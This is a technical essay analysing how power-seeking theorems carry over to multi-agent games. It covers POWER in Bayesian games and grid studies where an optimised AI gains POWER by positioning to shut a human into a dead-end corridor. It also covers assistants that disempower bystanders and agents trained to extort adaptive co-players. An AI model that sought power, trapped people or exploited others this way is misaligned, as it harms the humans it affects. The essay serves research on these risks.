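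When the other players use a mixture of whole policies, they draw one at random and keep it. The learner can't see which one they drew, so strictly speaking the training problem is a POMDP. Bighashdel and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and give two solutions. One is to let the state be the complete history. The other is to use Kuhn's theorem, by which any random draw over whole policies is equivalent to a policy that randomises afresh at each decision, provided the player using it forgets nothing.

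The equivalent policy may need to use the history. In the version where the agent keeps returning to the gate, the equivalent gatekeeper tosses a coin at the first request to decide whether to be obliging or contrary, and then stays that way. Bighashdel and colleagues average over the other players' actions with the same formula as Tᵢ above, which is correct only if s records the relevant history. Zhu and Lin's negative result is about averaging based on the current state alone, so the two papers are consistent.

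Within a round, the induced MDP is stationary. Between rounds, the pools grow and the mixtures usually change, so each player faces a different induced MDP, and an earlier best response may now do badly. PSRO therefore computes new best responses each round.

This takes many games because standard PSRO trains every player separately. Bighashdel and colleagues instead record one set of games under the current mixtures and train all the players on it. They tested this in Leduc poker, a small two-player card game, and measured how much the players could still gain by switching to best responses. When the players only reused the recorded games, this gain stopped falling while it was still well above standard PSRO's level, because the games didn't cover enough of the situations that matter for finding a best response. When the players also tried out their newest candidate policies during recording,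 the results came close to those of standard PSRO with half as many training games. The formula for the induced MDP is exact, but a player that has to learn the MDP from experience can learn only the parts its data covers.

### When an extra option makes a player worse off

An induced MDP describes what player i can achieve while the others keep their policies. It doesn't describe what the others would do if player i's options changed. A game with a single round is enough to show how much this matters. Row chooses U or D, column chooses L or R (moves in this game, not places in the gate example), and each cell lists row's payoff and then column's:

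| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose at first that row can only play U. Column's best response is L, and both players get 2. Now suppose row can also play D. If column stays at L, row switches to D and its payoff rises from 2 to 3. But D is better for row whatever column does, so if column knows that row has this option, it will expect D and choose R. Row then gets 1, so having the option lowers its payoff by 1.

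Within one induced MDP, adding an option never lowers the optimal value, because every policy that was available before is still available and has the same value. The proof of the power-seeking theorems relies on this fact. In the game above, giving row the option D enlarges row's set of policies, but it also changes column's best response, which puts row in a different induced MDP. Row loses more from the change in column's response than it gains from the extra policies.

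Row would therefore be better off giving up D, provided column could see it do so. Garrido-Merchán analyses a similar game in which one player, the leader, can commit to a policy before the other moves. Without commitment the leader earns 2. Committing to play its two actions equally often earns it 3.5, if the other player breaks ties in its favour. A leader limited to deterministic policies can still earn 3, two-thirds of the possible gain, by committing to the second action every time, so Garrido-Merchán is mistaken in saying that such a leader "captures none of it".

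Extra options can't do this kind of damage in a zero-sum game, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, recall the classic result that a player's equilibrium value in such a game is the most it can guarantee against any opponent:

V⋆(s) = max over μ of [ min over ν of V(μ, ν, s) ]

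Here μ is the player's own policy and ν is the opponent's. Giving the player more policies cannot lower the maximum, even after the opponent has adjusted. The harm in the two-by-two game is possible because row and column share some interests. Both prefer (2, 2) to (1, 1), and D prevents them from reaching (2, 2).

Even in zero-sum games, fixing the opponent's policy can make a player look stronger than it is. Yan and colleagues note that the best value against a fixed opponent is never below the equilibrium value, and it can be far higher. In a two-state zero-sum game from Garrido-Merchán, the row player can guarantee 4.74 from the first state. If the column player's policy is fixed so that it plays its first action a quarter of the time, row's best response earns 13.29. When the game is not zero-sum, fixing the opponent's policy can also make a player look weaker than it is. In the two-by-two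 game with only U available, row gets 2 in equilibrium but 0 if column's policy is fixed at R.

An induced MDP can represent a column player who reacts to row's options, as long as the state shows which options row has. For example, in a larger game, row might first choose between a room where it can only play U and a room where it can play U or D. If column's fixed policy is L in the first room and R in the second, the induced MDP correctly values the rooms at 2 and 1, and row avoids the room with more options. If the fixed policy is L in both, the values are 2 and 3, and row prefers the room with more options. Both are valid induced MDPs of the same game. Choosing between them requires a prediction of what column will do, which the reduction takes as an input.

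## Power measured against players who do not adapt

An induced MDP has an optimal value for every reward function, so POWER can also be defined for a player in a Markov game. It is the average, over many reward functions, of the best the player could do while the other players' policies stay fixed. This measure therefore assumes that the player can change its behaviour without the others changing theirs.

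### POWER in a one-round game

The forum users midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, worked this out for games with a single round. They are Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems. Their setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player learns its own goal privately before acting. Chance gives each player i a type tᵢ, which determines its reward function, from a joint distribution that all the players know. The players then act at the same moment, and player i receives rᵢ(tᵢ, a), where a is the list of everyone's actions. A strategy σᵢ gives player i's action, or its probabilities over actions, for each type. Player i's POWER is

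POWER(i, σ) = E over tᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of E( rᵢ(tᵢ, a) | tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ ) ]

The inner average runs over the other players' types, given player i's own type, and over any randomness in their strategies. The maximum corresponds to player i's best response for that type, and the outer average runs over player i's possible types. Player i's strategy σᵢ does not affect the result.

Turner first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, then decided that this wasn't quite right. The published definition instead takes the other players' strategies as an input. A commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that this has the disadvantage of requiring someone to find out what the other players will actually do, which the earlier idea didn't.

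Turner later added a warning to a copy of Stavrianos's post, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. Rewards during training shape an AI's behaviour, but the AI doesn't necessarily come to aim for them. The warning doesn't change the mathematics, but it matters to anyone who reads an average over reward functions as an average over the goals of real AI systems.

### The constant-sum result

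A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game

Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. Write uᵢ(σ) for the payoff player i actually expects under σ. For each type, the best available action earns at least as much as the player's actual mixture of actions, because a maximum is never below an average. Averaging over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ uᵢ(σ), and adding this up over the players gives

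Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σᵢ uᵢ(σ) = c

The two sides are equal only if no player could do better by changing its strategy, whatever type chance gives it. This is the definition of equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

The difference between POWER(i, σ) and uᵢ(σ) is what player i could gain by switching strategy while the other players keep theirs. Total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of these gains. Bighashdel and colleagues tracked the same kind of quantity in Leduc poker to see how far their players were from equilibrium.

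In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets 1 if the coins agree, the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so c = 1. Each player has only one type.

| Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Matcher's POWER | Mismatcher's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| heads half the time | heads half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| heads 60% of the time | heads half the time | 1/2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
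| heads 60% of the time | tails | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

When both play heads, the matcher earns 1. The mismatcher earns 0 but could earn 1 by switching to tails, so both players have a POWER of 1. At the equilibrium, where both randomise evenly, neither can expect to earn more than 1/2.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, found it odd that total POWER is greater when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the formal result was right and the intuition wrong. The result seems odd because the total adds up opportunities that exclude each other. When both players show heads, each could get 1 if the other kept showing heads, which makes the sum 2, but they could never both get 1 at the same time.

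adamShimi's main objection was that the theorem puts a clean formal shape on something "pretty obvious": if one player gets better at a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want. Turner answered that people also believed in instrumental convergence (the idea that agents with different goals pursue similar subgoals) before anyone had formal results about it. Turner valued having a proof that uses the same notion of POWER as the single-agent theorems. Nor had the result been obvious to Turner, who had expected total POWER to be constant whatever the players did. After rereading the proof, adamShimi was a little more enthusiastic.

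Total POWER can rise when a player's strategy improves, although Stavrianos and Turner write that it "tends to decrease." In the last two rows of the table, the mismatcher raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 by switching to a best response, always showing tails. That is easy to exploit, so the matcher's POWER doubles and total POWER rises from 1.1 to 1.6. The theorem gives the minimum total POWER and where the players reach it, but it doesn't imply that each improvement brings the total closer to that minimum.

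The theorem also averages over goals less than the definition suggests. The players' rewards must add up to c for every combination of types. If only player 1's type changes, everyone else's rewards stay the same, so player 1's must stay the same too. Types can therefore affect rewards only if some combinations never occur, for example because two players are always assigned opposite goals. This means the theorem does not cover players whose goals vary independently.

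### Between opposed and shared goals

Stavrianos and Turner conjecture that POWER is scarce more generally, so one player tends to gain it at another's expense. Common-payoff games, where all players receive the same reward, are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. They suspect that total POWER in common-payoff games equals the sum of what each player could get if the others did exactly what that player wanted.

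That can't hold for every equilibrium. Suppose both players get 1 if their coins agree and 0 if they differ. If both always show heads, or both always show tails, each has POWER 1. If both randomise evenly, they are still in equilibrium, since neither can improve by switching alone, but each has POWER 1/2. Moving from this equilibrium to either of the others doubles both players' POWER.

*Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up post from the same project, tries to find a number that places any game between the two extremes. Its score is the highest total payoff the players could reach together minus the total they would get if each got its own favourite outcome. The score is 0 in a common-payoff game and negative when the players' favourite outcomes conflict. Matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1 scores −2. So does the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma,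 where each player is tempted to defect but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The post calls the tie a coincidence of the chosen payoffs and leaves open how any such score relates to POWER.

### A frozen human and an optimised AI

Most pairs of agents have goals that are neither opposed nor shared, and they meet more than once. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied such pairs by computing POWER on small grids (simonsdsuo is Simon Suo). One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI. They move at the same time, and a state records both their positions. The calculation has four steps:

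1. Draw a pair of reward functions, R_H and R_A, from a joint distribution. Each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of the other states' rewards.
2. Find the human's optimal policy π_H while the AI moves at random.
3. Freeze π_H and find the AI's optimal policy π_A against it.
4. Let the two policies play each other, and average the results over many pairs of reward functions.

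The two measures of POWER are then

POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_H(s | π_H, π_A) − R_H(s) ]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V_A(s | π_A, π_H) − R_A(s) ]

where V_H and V_A are the values the two agents get when these policies meet. (A shorter statement of the human's formula in the post subtracts R_A(s), which must be a slip.)

Freezing the policies avoids having to choose between equilibria. If each agent's policy had to be optimal against the other's, the agents' values would depend on which equilibrium they were in, as in the game where both players want their coins to match. Harris and Suo order the steps this way because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that the human appears to stand still, just as evolution appears to stand still to a human.

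The formulas for POWER_A and POWER_H look alike but measure different things. V_A is an optimal value, so POWER_A is ordinary POWER in the induced MDP, averaged over fixed human policies. V_H is not optimal, because the human chose a policy for an AI that moves at random but faces one that follows π_A. POWER_H therefore measures how well that policy performs against π_A. A human who could respond to π_A would do at least as well from every state.

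In Harris and Suo's method, the AI also optimises separately against each human policy, so in effect it knows which policy it faces, while Stavrianos and Turner's players do not. For example, the opponent from the previous section has drawn either "always heads" or "always tails", each equally likely. A player who must choose one action without knowing the draw is right half the time, so its POWER is 1/2 by Stavrianos and Turner's definition. It would be 1 by Harris and Suo's method.

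### What happened on the grids

The smallest grid has 3 × 3 cells. Each of the two agents can be in any cell, which makes 81 joint states. The agents can share a cell and cannot block each other. Harris and Suo computed each agent's POWER in every joint state, then the correlation between the two agents' values.

With identical reward functions, the correlation is 1. The human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human is in a corner (0.921) than when they swap positions (0.914), because the AI makes better use of the centre for their shared goals. With independent reward functions, the correlation is about −0.5, and the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. Harris and Suo call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that agents with unrelated goals still tend to value opposite situations.

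The agents' goals are "unrelated" in that their preferences are independent, but each agent's reward depends on the joint state, so the other agent's position matters as much as its own. When the AI moves, it changes the reward the human gets in every cell. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, then on this grid the human's POWER would depend only on the human's position, and the AI's POWER only on the AI's position. The correlation between them would be exactly zero, because every pair of positions occurs exactly once among the 81 states. The conflict comes from the agents having independent preferences about a shared situation, which is a stronger condition than having separate projects.

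Harris and Suo also asked how similar the goals must be to remove the conflict. They made the two reward functions identical with probability β and independent otherwise, which gives a reward correlation of β. The correlation in POWER reached zero at a β of about 0.2. This threshold could be different if every pair had slightly similar goals, rather than one pair in five having identical goals and the rest having unrelated ones.

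Correlated goals also change the environment the AI faces. In the gate example, suppose the gatekeeper can open only R1 or R2, has a goal of its own, and always follows the policy that is best against an agent that names doors at random. That policy is to open the door the gatekeeper prefers, regardless of which one the agent names. If the two goals are independent, the agent faces the same mixture of gatekeepers whatever its goal, so each gatekeeper's policy can stay fixed while the agent's goal varies. If the goals are identical, the gate always leads to whichever of R1 and R2 the agent prefers. Each gatekeeper's policy is still fixed, but the transition rule now varies with the agent's goal, which the power-seeking theorems do not allow. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, the POWER of the gate rises from 1/2 with independent goals to 2/3 with identical ones, although the agent's choice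 of name makes no difference in either case.

A larger grid, a maze with 31 cells, let Harris and Suo test physical interference. They computed the POWER correlation for independent goals, first letting the agents share a cell and then forbidding it:

| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell (961 states) | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| No-overlap rule (930 states) | −0.45 | −0.45 |

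The no-overlap rule makes short-sighted agents less opposed. When they stand side by side in a corridor, each blocks the other, so both have less POWER than they would apart. In one such state, the rule lowers the human's POWER from 0.680 to 0.640. In another state, where the AI stands farther away at a junction, the human's POWER hardly changes (0.653 to 0.651).

The rule makes the opposition worse for far-sighted agents. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and the AI's POWER is highest when the human is inside and the AI is two steps from being able to shut the human in. The human's POWER is low in the same states. In a reply to a comment, Harris adds that the AI has more POWER when it could block the corridor than when it stands in the entrance, where it would give up its own freedom of movement. Harris and Suo tried different discount rates and saw this effect appear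 fairly suddenly somewhere above γ = 0.9.

A human who adapted might stay out of the corridor. The frozen human learned its policy alongside an AI that would block the exit only by accident, so it had little reason to treat the corridor as a trap. It is unknown how much of the −0.45 would remain if the human could learn from being shut in. The result also depends on how the AI behaves in step 2. In early tests, the optimised AI could more easily exploit a human trained against a deterministic AI than one trained against random moves. Harris and Suo describe their evidence as a set of examples rather than a systematic study, and note that real rewards are often sparser than the uniform ones they used.

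### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study an agent meant to help. They test it in Disempower-Grid, a 5 × 5 grid with walls, movable boxes and three agents: a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and bystander follow fixed path-planning rules towards their own goals. Only the assistant learns, and its training ignores the bystander.

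Yang and colleagues measure empowerment, which, unlike POWER, uses no reward function. It is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later state, or how much knowing the actions helps to predict where the agent ends up. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, since it ends up in much the same place whatever it does. They count the bystander as disempowered if its total discounted empowerment over an episode is lower with the trained assistant than with one that acts at random. This test compares what a second party can do with and without the agent's interference, which the single-agent theorems do not.

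They trained assistants in 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and the other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
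| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Giving the assistant more abilities doesn't reliably increase harm. The power to freeze the bystander for three steps raises the rate of harm from 58% to 96% for one objective but slightly lowers it for the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise to remove, whereas the user's empowerment score is already calculated as if the bystander moves at random. Sometimes the assistant does harm by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander starts boxed into a corner, and the assistant leaves it there because the user never has a reason to go there.

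The experiment shows that harm to a bystander can arise without any hostile goal, and that it depends heavily on the assistant's objective. These rates don't show that assistance usually harms bystanders. They include any fall in empowerment, however small, and where the rate is 43%, the bystander did at least as well in the other 57 layouts as with the random assistant. The layouts also aren't a neutral sample, because the generator is designed to start the user where boxes can trap it.

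The paper's theorem adds little to this. It assumes that the assistant often enough chooses actions that help the user and harm the bystander, and that any gains to the bystander elsewhere are smaller than the resulting losses. It concludes that the bystander loses overall, which follows almost directly from these assumptions. The hard part is predicting when a trained assistant will choose such actions.

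Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this joint objective in 106 layouts where an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but it reduced the user's reward.

The bystander in these experiments follows the same planning rule throughout. The procedure for estimating empowerment looks three steps ahead and assumes the other agents move at random, although the formal definition uses their actual policies. The estimate therefore reflects a box that the assistant has already put in a doorway, but not the assistant's intention to put one there next. Yang and colleagues state that theirs is not an equilibrium analysis and leave adaptive bystanders to future work. In one layout, the assistant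 stays on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode and the bystander keeps trying to reach it, whereas a person who remembered the last few attempts would probably try something else.

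## Writing the other players' memory and learning into the state

A bystander who remembers failed attempts may move differently from the same grid positions at different times. An MDP whose states record only positions cannot represent this, because its transition rule has to be stationary. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes stationarity as the key assumption in defining MDPs. The usual way to restore stationarity is to include the other player's memory in the state.

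### A gatekeeper who remembers

Suppose the gatekeeper opens a door only when the agent names it twice in a row, and otherwise leaves the agent at the gate. Naming R1 at the gate then opens R1 if the agent also named R1 on the previous step, and does nothing if it didn't. No transition rule over the five original states can describe this gatekeeper, but a rule over seven states can, with the gate split into three:

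| State | Name R1 | Name R2 |
|---|---|---|
| gate, nothing named yet | gate, R1 named last | gate, R2 named last |
| gate, R1 named last | R1 | gate, R2 named last |
| gate, R2 named last | gate, R1 named last | R2 |

This gatekeeper's memory gives the agent a new option: it can stay at the gate forever by naming the two doors alternately. If all three gate states carry the same reward, a patient agent goes left only when L has a higher reward than the gate, R1 and R2. This happens in 30 of the 120 assignments, compared with 40 before. (The count changes again if goals can distinguish the three gate states.)

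The same construction works for any finite memory. Let m stand for everything the other players remember, and suppose a fixed rule updates m after each step. Their policies can depend on both s and m, so the chance of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) when player i takes action aᵢ is

T̃(s′, m′ | s, m, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s, m) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

where the sum runs over the actions a₋ᵢ after which the memory becomes m′. This is the earlier average over the other players' actions, with m added. Garrido-Merchán states both versions in the same proposition. The date appears nowhere in the formula, so the enlarged problem is a stationary MDP, provided the agent can see m.

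Zhu and Lin study players who remember the last K steps. Each remembered step consists of a state and everyone's actions in it, and each new step pushes out the oldest. With S states and A combinations of actions, the number of enlarged states is

S · (1 + SA + (SA)² + … + (SA)ᴷ)

The shorter histories are there because players have fewer than K steps to remember early on. The gate example has 5 states and 50 combinations of actions (two for the agent times 25 instructions). One step of memory gives 1,255 enlarged states, and two steps give 313,755. Most of these can never occur there, since an agent that was just in R1 cannot now be in L. In games that players can repeat freely, most can occur.

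Zhu and Lin prove that if every other player remembers K steps, player i has a deterministic best response that also uses only K steps of memory. A longer memory would not help player i, because the enlarged problem is again a finite MDP. If the other players' memories differ in length, matching the longest is enough. Zhu and Lin also prove that for every finite K there is an equilibrium in which all players use K steps of memory, though they may have to randomise.

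It is often better to record what the other player's behaviour depends on than to record recent steps, which can be wasteful or even inadequate. For example, a guard who never readmits a visitor who once lied needs to remember only whether the visitor has lied, but no fixed number of recent steps is sure to include the lie. Garrido-Merchán notes that if each of n − 1 opponents is a machine with k internal states, the agent needs to track only kⁿ⁻¹ combinations of those states.

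### Tit-for-tat as an MDP

In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

The game has only one state, since every round has the same rules. An agent that left the opponent's memory out of the state might treat tit-for-tat as a player who cooperates with some fixed probability. Defecting would then seem best at every discount rate, because it earns 2 more than cooperating if the opponent cooperates and 1 more if the opponent defects.

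Garrido-Merchán instead uses two states, one in which tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. The agent's current move determines the next state. From the first round, only three plans can be optimal:

always cooperate: 3/(1 − γ)

alternate, starting with a defection: 5/(1 − γ²)

always defect: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)

Always defecting is best when γ is below 1/4, alternating is best between 1/4 and 2/3, and always cooperating is best from 2/3 upwards. At γ = 0.6, always cooperating yields 7.5, alternating yields 7.81 and always defecting yields 6.5. At γ = 0.8, the values in the same order are 15, 13.9 and 9.

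The agent still maximizes only its own payoff, and it cooperates because defecting now makes the next round worse. Garrido-Merchán contrasts this with grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. Grim trigger's punishment is harsher, so cooperation becomes optimal at a lower threshold, γ = 1/2.

### How a reactive player changes the agent's options

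Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states, but in the two-state model the agent's payoff also depends on its own move. Using the last pair of moves as the state solves this. The four states and their rewards, with the agent's move written first, are CC (3), CD (0), DC (5) and DD (1).

Tit-for-tat copies the agent's last move, so the agent can go from either CC or CD to CC or DC, and from either DC or DD to CD or DD. Play begins as if the last pair had been CC. Under any stationary deterministic policy, the agent eventually repeats a cycle of states, and six cycles are possible:

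| Cycle | Dominated? |
|---|---|
| CC forever | no |
| DD forever | no |
| DC, CD | no |
| CC, DC, CD | yes |
| DD, CD, DC | yes |
| CC, DC, DD, CD | yes |

In each dominated cycle, the agent chooses differently in two states that offer the same options. In the cycle CC, DC, CD, for example, it moves from CC to DC but from CD to CC, although both next states are available each time. If one of them is worth more, the agent should choose it in both cases, so no goal can make this cycle the unique best option. The cycle's long-run shares are also a mixture of those of two other cycles, with a weight of one third on "CC forever" and two thirds on the alternation between DC and CD.

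Against a constant defector, only CD and DD can occur after the first round. The three possible cycles are CD forever, DD forever and alternating between them. The alternation is dominated, which leaves two undominated options, compared with three against tit-for-tat. A player who reacts can therefore give the agent more options than one who doesn't.

Suppose the agent first makes a permanent choice between these two opponents, and the state records which one it chose. Swapping CD against the defector with CC against tit-for-tat, and swapping the two DD states, maps the agent's two undominated options against the defector to two of its undominated options against tit-for-tat. By Theorem 6.13, choosing tit-for-tat is then optimal for most reward functions. If the eight rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a patient agent prefers tit-for-tat with probability 271/480, or about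 56%. Without the extra option of alternating between DC and CD, the probability would be exactly one half.

Against an opponent playing grim trigger, the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the gate example. At CC the agent can keep cooperating forever, or it can defect and pass through DC to a permanent choice between CD and DD. CC corresponds to L, DC to the gate, and CD and DD to R1 and R2. Of the 24 ways to assign four distinct rewards to these states, a patient agent keeps cooperating in 8 and defects in the other 16.

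With the actual payoffs, the agent cooperates, since 3 is more than either 0 or 1. Most goals favor provoking grim trigger, but that majority includes goals for which the best outcome is to cooperate forever with someone who always defects. Few people who describe this game would have such a goal in mind.

### Players who learn

Suppose that, in the version of the gate example where R1 and R2 lead back to the gate, the gatekeeper opens the named door with probability p, which starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.1 after each request until it reaches 1. If the agent's state records only its location, the transition probabilities change over time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general case, in which an agent's expected return can change because the other players have updated their policies, even though its own policy and the rules of the game stay the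 same.

Changes in the other players' policies undermine the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent learning algorithms. Garrido-Merchán adds that the agent's stored experience goes out of date, since it comes from games against policies the other players no longer use.

Adding p to the state solves the problem for this gatekeeper. There are only six values of p, and the rule for moving between them never changes. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give a general version, which they call an active Markov game. Each player has parameters θ, the numbers that determine its policy, and an update rule U. After each step, U gives the probabilities of the player's next parameters. For an agent facing learners, the transition rule over the enlarged state (s, θ₋ᵢ) is

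T̃(s′, θ′₋ᵢ | s, θ₋ᵢ, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s; θ₋ᵢ) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · U₋ᵢ(θ′₋ᵢ | θ₋ᵢ, τ)

where the sum runs over a₋ᵢ, and τ stands for what the learners take from the latest step: the state, everyone's actions, their own rewards and the next state. The agent's action is part of τ, so the agent can influence what the others learn. Its reward isn't, so the learners respond to its behaviour but not directly to its goal. (Players who can read the agent's policy are a different matter.)

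Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-state Markov Games*, similarly combines the parameters of all the learners and the latest step of the game into a single Markov chain. Kerzreho calls this chain "time-inhomogeneous", meaning that its transition probabilities change over time. That seems to be a slip, because the formula for those probabilities doesn't depend on the time step. The probabilities change over time only if one leaves the parameters out of the state.

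A learner with a fixed update rule and fixed starting parameters can also be seen as a player with a long memory, because its parameters depend only on what has happened so far and perhaps on chance. Zhu and Lin treat such a learner as following one fixed strategy that depends on the whole history.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents for which the two descriptions overlap. The agents were sequence models, neural networks that take the whole record of an episode as input. Each episode was a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Half the time an agent faced another learning agent, and otherwise it faced a simple opponent whose chance of cooperating depended only on both players' moves in the previous round. Each agent's parameters changed only between episodes.

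When Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the simple opponents alone, it still adapted within an episode, inferring the opponent's strategy from its moves and shifting to a best response. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its ability to adapt, steering it into cooperating on unequal terms and taking the larger share of the reward. If the state includes the episode's history, the frozen agent is part of a stationary environment, even though it adapts within the episode.

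### When the agent cannot see what the others have learned

The enlarged problem is an MDP only if the agent can observe the other players' memory or parameters. Otherwise it is a POMDP. The same was true of the opponent who secretly drew a policy before play began, but here the hidden part changes over time. Kim and colleagues note that in practice an agent cannot directly observe other agents' parameters or update rules, so their algorithm estimates both from the others' actions.

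*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) treats the other players' parameters as the hidden state of a POMDP that spans many episodes, so the agent needs a record that goes back further than the current episode. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) distinguishes the history within an episode, which is enough to play tit-for-tat, from the history of earlier episodes, which shows how an opponent is learning.

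Making the hidden part visible can change how agents behave. In one test, Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start of an episode which simple strategy it faced, or that it faced another learner. These agents ended up defecting against each other, whereas agents that had to work out who they were facing learned to cooperate. Weis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that agents that already know their opponent don't need to adapt during an episode, so their opponents have no adaptation to influence. The test used trained agents, so it doesn't establish what optimal agents would do.

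Meulemans and Kobayashi's construction also requires the other players' learning algorithms to stay constant. If a player revises its algorithm, the state must include the current algorithm, and the rule for revising it must be fixed. If that rule can change too, the state must also include the rule, with a fixed rule for changing it, and so on.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that methods for influencing other learners often assume those learners aren't doing the same. If they are, each player has to predict a player who is predicting it, and so on without end. In their approach, the agent predicts what will happen from the whole history, so it doesn't need a compact state. Its predictions converge to the truth if its initial hypotheses include the true one. That condition is hard to guarantee because the hypotheses must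 cover other agents that make the same kind of predictions.

### States that never recur

The theorems assume finitely many states, but parameters are often continuous, which makes the number of enlarged states infinite. For a learner running on a computer, this is partly a technicality, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The number of states is still enormous. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings.

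Recurrence is a bigger problem for the long-run theorems. The gatekeeper who becomes more obliging always opens the named door from the sixth request on, so in the long run the agent has the same options as with a gatekeeper who was obliging all along. Now suppose the probability is instead 1/2 on the first request, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on, approaching 1 without reaching it. After a while an agent would hardly notice the difference, but no enlarged state at the gate, R1 or R2 ever occurs twice. The long-run share of each is zero, so an agent that keeps making requests has an RSD consisting entirely of zeros. Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 compare RSDs, which are now the same for every way of continuing to make requests.

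Some standard learning rules have this property. In fictitious play, each player estimates how often the others choose each action and best responds to that estimate. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar, 2022) studies a version in which the size of each update depends on the round number. Suppose the estimate is the share of past rounds in which the opponent showed heads. Another head moves the estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 after one head and one tail, but only from 1/2 to 51/101 after 50 of each. The next estimate depends on the round number as well as the current estimate, so the state must include the round number, which never repeats.

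A state can fail to recur even without a clock. A learner using multiplicative weights gives each action a weight and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on what that action would have earned. Suppose the factor is 1.1 for each point of payoff, and the learner is playing a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting earns it 2 points more than cooperating if the agent cooperates, and 1 point more if the agent defects. The ratio of the defecting weight to the cooperating weight then grows by a factor of 1.21 or 1.1 every round, whatever the agent does. The ratio never returns to an earlier value, and the learner ends up defecting almost all the time.

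Recording the whole history in the state always makes a problem Markov, but the state then grows with every step. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that, for environments in general, no simpler summary of the past is always sufficient.

The definitions behind the discounted results are less affected. A visit at time t is still weighted by γᵗ, so visit distributions exist even if no state recurs. But the orbits of goals are now infinite, and although the proof can still pair goals, a pairing within an infinite set doesn't establish a majority. The even numbers, for instance, can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers.

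Existing long-run theories for learners fit the shutdown results poorly. Kim and colleagues describe where learning ends up by a distribution over states and policies that may repeat in a cycle. This distribution generally depends on where play starts, so they remove the dependence by assuming that every state can be reached from every other and adding vanishing noise to the players' updates. The best achievable average reward is then the same from every starting point, so a patient agent has no reason to avoid any particular state. Kerzreho approximates slow learning with a differential equation, under an assumption that rules out games with two or more permanent end states. The gate example and the shutdown problems covered by Corollary 6.14 violate both assumptions.

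Another possible replacement for RSDs is the "menu" in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024). An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run distributions over pairs of actions that an opponent can bring about against it. This is more promising because pairs of actions recur even when the learner's internal state doesn't. The menu for tit-for-tat contains every mixture of CC forever, DD forever and the alternation between DC and CD. The menu for the multiplicative-weights learner in the prisoner's dilemma contains only mixtures of CD and DD, the same as for a constant defector.

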